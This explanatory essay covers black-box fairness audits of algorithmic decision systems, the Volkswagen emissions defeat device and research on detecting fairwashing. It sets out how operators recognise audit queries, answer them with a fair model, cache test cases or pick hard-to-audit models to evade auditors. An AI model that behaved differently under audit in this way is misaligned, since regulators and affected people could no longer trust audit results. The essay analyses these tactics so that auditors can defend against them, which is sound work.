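Discrimination often shows up only across many cases, so black-box audits are a natural way to look for it. Suppose an employer uses a model to screen job applicants. The auditor submits 1,000 invented résumés, half from men and half from women, and compares the acceptance rates. Under the 80% rule, a common US test, the lower rate should be at least 80% of the higher one.

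An employer that recognises the auditor's test résumés can answer them with a fair model and keep using an unfair one on real applicants. Researchers call this fairwashing.

### Volkswagen's two calibrations

Volkswagen did the same thing with diesel cars. According to the official violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the engine software recognised an emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the software turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

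DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators uncovered the software after researchers at West Virginia University analysed the cars' in-use emissions in 2014. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests.

### The impossibility argument

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor with a single interface can't detect this kind of cheating. Applied to the employer, the argument goes like this:

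1. The auditor sees only the answers that come back through one interface.
2. The employer can tell the auditor's résumés from those of real applicants.
3. The employer knows how the auditor measures fairness and what result passes.
4. At least one set of answers to the auditor's résumés passes.
5. The employer can send whatever answers it likes, regardless of what its real model does.
6. An honest employer with a fair model could have sent the same answers.
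7. So the auditor sees the same thing whether the employer is honest or cheating, and can't tell which.

A pass therefore certifies only the interface, not the system behind it. Sending more résumés doesn't help, because the employer can change those answers too.

Several of the premises are hard to avoid. Auditors often use a separate interface provided by the operator, so the operator can easily recognise them. Regulators generally have to say what counts as fair, since honest employers need to know what to aim for. Some set of answers must also be able to pass, because an audit that every employer fails would be pointless.

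The sixth premise is more open to dispute. A careless operator might send false answers that no sensible model would give, such as accepting a woman with no relevant experience and rejecting one with ten years of it, but Garcia Bourrée and colleagues rely on earlier research showing that an operator can make false answers consistent with each other. That seems right for an auditor who knows little about the job, but less so for one who knows which applicants a good model should accept.

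The argument doesn't show that operators cheat. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention that, during the 2024 European elections, researchers found significant differences between the data TikTok provided through its official interface and the data shown on its public one. Faulty software could also cause such differences, but nobody would have noticed them without a second source to compare.

### Comparing the answers with real decisions

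The simplest response is to check decisions from one interface against a second source. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose an audit that makes this comparison with a source the operator is less likely to manipulate, such as the website that ordinary users see.

If every case in one source has an exact match in the other, a single disagreement shows that something is wrong. Usually the match is imperfect. For example, the audit interface might have a field for gender while the public website accepts only a résumé, so the auditor has to guess the applicant's gender from the first name. Some answers will then appear to disagree even if the audited party is honest, and the auditor has to work out how many disagreements imperfect matching could explain.

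Suppose the employer's real model accepts 50% of men and 30% of women. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, so the employer fails the 80% rule. To pass, it has to show the auditor a rate of 40% for women, which it can do by changing some of their rejections to acceptances. If m and w are the real acceptance rates for men and women, the share of rejected women whose answers it must change is

g = (0.8m − w) / (1 − w) = (0.40 − 0.30) / 0.70 ≈ 14.3%

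or one in seven. (The paper's own formula for this share gives a negative number because of a slip in the algebra, so this version starts again from its definitions.)

Now suppose that 100 women whom the employer really did reject give the auditor their résumés, and the auditor submits them through the audit interface. An honest employer's interface should reject them all again, but assume that 5% come back accepted for innocent reasons, such as a typing error. If the employer changes a share g of the answers, the chance that any one answer disagrees with the real decision is

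0.95g + 0.05(1 − g)

The auditor will accuse the employer only if at least ten of the 100 answers disagree, which would happen to an honest employer about 3% of the time.

| Share of rejected women whose answers change | Expected disagreements in 100 | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 3% |
| 2% | 6.8 | 14% |
| 5% | 9.5 | 48% |
| 10% | 14.0 | 91% |
| 14.3% | 17.9 | 99% |

The comparison is reliable only when the employer changes about 10% of the answers or more. This employer has to change 14.3%, so it will almost certainly get caught. An employer that really accepts 38% of women has less unfairness to hide. It needs to change only 3.2% of the answers, and the auditor would catch it about 27% of the time. With 1,000 comparisons instead of 100, that chance would be above 95%.

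The method is vulnerable to a determined cheat because the employer has its own records of past applicants. It could recognise the 100 women, repeat their rejections faithfully, and change its answers only for résumés it has never seen. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that the operator switches models for all of the auditor's queries at once. The auditor can prevent selective changes by measuring acceptance rates on the same real résumés it uses for the comparison. An employer that discriminates would then fail the fairness test if it answered honestly and the comparison if it changed its answers. But an auditor with that many real decisions could measure fairness from them directly and would hardly need the interface.

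The other weakness is the 5% estimate of how often honest answers disagree. If the employer persuades the auditor that the rate is 18%, then 18 disagreements in 100 will look normal. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove this in general, and conclude that operators must never supply or influence the data behind the estimate.

The researchers tested the method on UCI Adult, a public set of census records, by training a model to predict who earns more than $50,000. The model gave women a favourable result at 24% of the men's rate. The researchers added French first names to the records and guessed gender from the last letter, which was right 94.2% of the time. The cheating interface passed the 80% rule once it changed about 32% of the women's unfavourable answers. They report a 70% chance of catching the cheating with 127 comparisons.

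That figure is hard to interpret because the formula they give yields nearly 100% for the same numbers. The formula also assumes that 32% of all compared answers change, although the operator changes only unfavourable answers to women. The experiment supports the idea that an imperfect second source can be good enough, but 127 comparisons isn't a reliable figure for planning an audit. The experiment was also a simulation in which the researchers played both the operator and the auditor.

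### What the auditor already knows

An auditor who can't get real decisions may still know what a competent model would say. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, use this to attack the premise that an honest employer could have sent the same answers. The auditor privately collects cases with known correct answers and sends them to the operator. If

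wrong answers / number of cases

is above a limit, the auditor concludes that no honest model would have produced them.

The auditor has to keep secret which models it would find plausible. Otherwise, the operator can pick one that is both plausible and fair, and use it to answer the auditor's queries. A public dataset is therefore useless for judging plausibility.

Without that knowledge, the operator's best strategy is to make its answers fair while changing as few as possible. Engineers solve the same problem when they repair an unfair model, and the researchers turned four published repair methods into attacks.

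An honest operator that had repaired its model for everyone might send the same answers as a cheat, and the auditor would accuse it of lying. The paper avoids false accusations by assuming that an honest model always falls within the auditor's limit. In practice, the auditor would have to loosen the limit to allow for honest repairs, which would also make it easier for cheats to pass.

The method also depends on how much the correct acceptance rates differ between groups. If men and women in the auditor's data should be accepted at the same rate, changing a biased model's answers to look fair tends to bring them closer to the correct ones, so the manipulation doesn't stand out.

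The researchers simulated audits on two datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a model predicted traits such as whether the person was smiling, and the auditor compared results for men and women. In US census data from Minnesota, a model predicted whether someone had a job, and the auditor compared results for white people and everyone else. The attacks could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between the groups, which was often all of the unfairness.

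They then counted only attacks that stayed within the auditor's limit and varied the number of cases from 100 to 5,000. When the model was judging smiles, the unfairness an operator could hide fell towards zero as the number of cases grew. In the other three set-ups they show, some unfairness stayed hidden at every number of cases tested.

Smiles are easy to judge, so good models make few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict limit on errors. On harder tasks the limit has to be looser, which lets an operator change more answers undetected. If honest models get up to 150 of 1,000 cases wrong, an operator whose real model gets only 100 wrong can change 50 correct answers without exceeding the limit. Predicting which applicants will do well in a job is much harder than spotting a smile, and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. This method will probably be weak in hiring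 and stronger for decisions with clear correct answers, such as reading the total on an invoice.

### Holding the operator to its earlier answers

An operator could also answer the audit honestly and switch models the next day. Yan and Zhang's manipulation-proof auditing tries to limit how much an operator can gain by doing this. It assumes that the audit answers come from the model in use at the time, and that any later model must give the same answers to the same cases because the auditor might ask again. Under these assumptions, the operator can't send whatever answers it likes.

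The auditor then asks how unfair a later model could be without contradicting the operator's earlier answers. If the auditor knows that the operator uses a simple kind of model, such as a weighted sum, the answers to a few well-chosen cases may determine the answers to most others.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, show that this stops working for models flexible enough to fit any set of answers. Take the gap between the acceptance rates of men and women, and let D be the largest difference in this gap between any two models that agree with all the answers so far. For a fully flexible model,

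D = 2 − (share of all possible male cases tested + share of all possible female cases tested)

D can't exceed 2, because the gap runs from −1 (only women accepted) to 1 (only men accepted). If an auditor tests 10% of the possible cases in each group, D is 1.8, so the auditor knows almost nothing about what the operator might do next. Reducing D to 0.1 would require testing 95% of the cases in each group. The formula depends only on the number of cases tested in each group, so choosing them carefully is no better than choosing the same number at random.

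This looks worse than the earlier sampling results, where a few dozen checks could expose widespread cheating. An insurer that has sealed its records can't change them after the draw, but this operator builds its new model after seeing which cases the auditor picked.

Real models aren't fully flexible, so Godinot and colleagues measured how much freedom different kinds give the operator. They tried 500 settings of four kinds of model, from simple weighted sums to large collections of decision trees, on three datasets covering the exam results of 395 students, the records of 6,172 criminal defendants and the incomes of 22,268 people. The auditor tested 10% of each dataset. More flexible models gave the operator more freedom, and for the students and the incomes, the most flexible models came close to the theoretical worst case. The effect was much smaller for the defendants.

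The models that predicted best were fairly easy to audit on the two larger datasets, so an honest operator would often choose one of those anyway. But a dishonest operator could pick the hardest model of its kind to audit and, in most cases, lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. This is a real problem for the large collections of trees. It matters little for the weighted sums, because on the larger datasets even the hardest of them to audit left the operator hardly any freedom.

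Godinot and colleagues didn't test large neural networks, but these can also fit almost any set of answers and still predict well, so they are unlikely to be easier to audit.

The rule that the operator must repeat its earlier answers is also weaker than it sounds. An employer can store the auditor's 1,000 résumés with the answers it gave, look them up if the auditor returns, and use any model it likes for everyone else. Preventing this completely would require the employer to commit to its model before the auditor chose the cases, and to prove that both the auditor and real applicants got answers from that model.

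### What each level of access can expose

Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than black-box access. How much more depends on the cheating they want to catch.

| What the auditor gets | Cheating it can expose | Cheating it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries through an audit interface | Unfairness, if the operator doesn't treat auditors differently | A separate model for the public |
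| Queries through the public website, posing as ordinary users | A separate model for auditors | Unfairness too small to show in a few dozen applications |
| Logs of real decisions | Unfair treatment of real people; answers to the auditor that differ from real decisions | Decisions that the operator never logged or logged falsely |
| A copy of the model | A built-in penalty for one group | An operator that hands over a model it doesn't use |
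| Staff and premises | Manual overrides, a second model on the server, instructions to treat auditors differently | Anything staff agree to hide before an announced visit |

With a copy of the model, the auditor can run millions of cases in private, so the employer can't recognise the test. But a person can learn little from reading the numbers inside a neural network, so the auditor still has to find a hidden penalty by trying cases.

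A copy of the model is much more useful with logs. The auditor can run logged applications through it and check whether the results match what applicants were told at the time, which would expose an employer that handed over the wrong model. If the applicants hold signed receipts, the employer can't easily alter the log to match that model.

Visits and interviews can reveal things that no file shows. If a manager rejects every applicant over 55 by hand after the model has approved them, the outcome is unfair even though the model is fair. An employee may say so in an interview, especially if the law protects whistleblowers. But visits are the most expensive kind of access, and an auditor can leak any trade secrets learned there.

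### Testing rights for the person refused

All these audits look for patterns across many people. A woman whose application the model rejected wants to know whether that decision was wrong, and she can't learn that from an audit that finds a 3% difference between groups.

The usual remedy for a person affected by an automated decision is an explanation. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that this isn't enough, because a person who learns that her score was 0.73 can't check it, try alternatives or produce evidence against it. He proposes evidentiary rights, which would let her test the system herself.

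Under the proposal, she would have 30 days after the rejection to ask for access. The employer would then have to let her submit up to 50 altered versions of her application to the model version that rejected her, and show her the score and percentile for each. She would have grounds for appeal if an alteration that shouldn't matter

- turned the rejection into an acceptance,
- moved her by more than 15 percentile points, or by more than 5 if she was already close to the limit, or
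- was one of at least three that fitted a known pattern of discrimination.

In Stewart's invented example, an employer's model rejects Maria, aged 58, because she scores 0.42 and the minimum is 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer then has to explain why the score changed, though the change doesn't prove discrimination. If the employer has deleted the model version that rejected her, the presumption is in her favour.

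People will disagree about which alterations shouldn't matter. Stewart gives the example of replacing "25 years' experience" with "extensive experience". An employer could reasonably say these are different claims. He leaves such disputes to whoever hears the appeal.

He supports the proposal with 168 legal and regulatory cases about automated decisions. Of the cases that had ended, people who got some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and those who got none succeeded in 1 of 11.

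The difference is much weaker evidence than it looks. Stewart himself says that lawyers tend to take cases they can prove, and that strong cases may get both access and a good outcome. When he was unsure how to classify a case, he recorded partial access if the claim was specific enough to test and no access if it stayed general. Vague claims would probably lose more often regardless of access. He was also the only coder, and another table in the paper counts 13 finished cases without access instead of 11.

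Access to an algorithm doesn't guarantee success in court either. In six cases against online platforms, plaintiffs examined the algorithms in detail and still lost, because US law shields platforms from that kind of liability. Procedural fairness is a better argument for testing rights, and it is the one Stewart emphasizes most. It requires that a person be able to present evidence before someone rules against her.

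### Secrecy, gaming and cost

Operators have good reason to be wary of allowing 50 queries per rejected applicant, because the answers could reveal a model that a company may have spent years building.

Stewart replies that applicants would see only how the model behaves, and that 50 queries cover less than 1% of the possible input combinations for a system with 10 to 50 inputs. This argument is convincing for a complicated model but not for a simple one. Four well-chosen photographs and their scores would reveal the home insurer's three-input formula, and 50 well-chosen queries would likewise reveal a weighted sum of 49 inputs. Showing only rounded scores or the decision would slow copying, but it would also hide some of the smaller differences that give grounds for appeal.

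Gaming is a separate worry, because applicants who learn what the model rewards can coach others. Stewart points to fair housing testing in the US, where people have posed as tenants since 1968 to see whether landlords treat them differently, without much gaming. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because learning that a landlord discriminates doesn't help anyone fake a good application, whereas Maria would also learn that modern technical terms raise her score.

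For employers, this is tolerable if the model rewards things that are hard to fake. It is more serious for a home insurer, because a homeowner who could submit 50 altered photographs would soon learn what kind of stain gets a claim paid. In insurance, Stewart would allow only limited testing or testing through a licensed representative. For fraud detection, Stewart would require a representative, who could tell the homeowner that the model had treated the photograph inconsistently without saying which feature caused it.

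Stewart estimates the cost of testing from the costs of two existing rights. Americans dispute about 8 million credit records a year, or 4% of the people with active credit, at $5–10 each, and European companies spend €15–50 on each request for personal data. He expects testing to add a single-digit percentage to the cost of running a system.

The 4% is probably too low, because it describes people with active credit, most of whom haven't just been refused anything. But the cost looks manageable even if everyone asks. At the upper figure, an employer that rejected 200 people a day would pay €10,000 a day, or €1,000 if one in ten asked. Setting up the interface and keeping old model versions would cost extra.

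A more basic problem is that the employer knows every query in the testing interface is a test, so it could run a second model there that ignores age and gender. Unlike an ordinary auditor, Maria knows her real score, 0.42. If she first submits her application unchanged and gets a different score, she has caught the employer. But the second model could return 0.42 for that application and nearly the same for every altered version, and she would conclude that her age made no difference.

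Stewart compares the danger with emissions fraud. He proposes unannounced tests by regulators, using alterations that the employer doesn't expect, along with penalties and a log of whether the system handles tests differently. The unexpected alterations would catch an employer that had prepared only for common ones, but not one that runs a separate model for tests. To detect a separate model, the regulator needs real decisions to compare with the test results, or access to the servers.

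### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with full access can still choose to overlook problems. In most financial audits, the audited company pays the auditor, so an auditor that gives a client a failing result may lose that client.

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, count an auditor as independent if it has no contract with the operator, or if the operator pays it but strict safeguards apply. The safeguards they list include banning auditors from selling other services to the same client, making them legally liable for false assurance, and having the government choose them. They note that New York City's law on hiring software and the EU's Digital Services Act set rules on who may be an auditor, while the EU's AI Act contains no guidance on independence.

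Most of the authors work for BABL AI, a company that sells such audits. This gives them practical knowledge and also an interest in a market where operators hire private auditors.

Their preference for indirect verification deserves particular caution. In direct assessment, as they define it, the auditor tests the system. In indirect verification, the operator runs the tests and the auditor checks the documents. They favour the indirect method because it takes less work, and because an auditor who runs the tests may find it hard to judge the quality of those tests impartially.

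Letting the operator choose the cases, run the model and write the report makes sense if the operator might be careless, but it gives almost no protection against one that cheats. Volkswagen, for example, could have supplied excellent documents from its own test bench. If the concern is that an auditor may not be impartial, a second auditor can review the first one's tests.

Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. The home insurer could pay a fixed fee into a fund, and the regulator could draw an auditor at random from an approved list. The auditor would then have no reason to please the insurer in the hope of being hired again. The regulator can require relevant experience before it lists a firm, in case an insurer objects that a randomly chosen firm doesn't know its business.

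This doesn't help if the regulator is too close to the insurers, or if every firm on the list also wants consulting work from them. Publishing the results lets outsiders notice an auditor that never fails anyone. Lam and colleagues want at least part of every result to be public, and say that for most audits of algorithms, neither the outcome nor the procedure is currently published, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. The report should also state what access the auditor had and who chose the test cases, since a pass based on tests through the operator's own interface is much weaker evidence than one based on real decisions.
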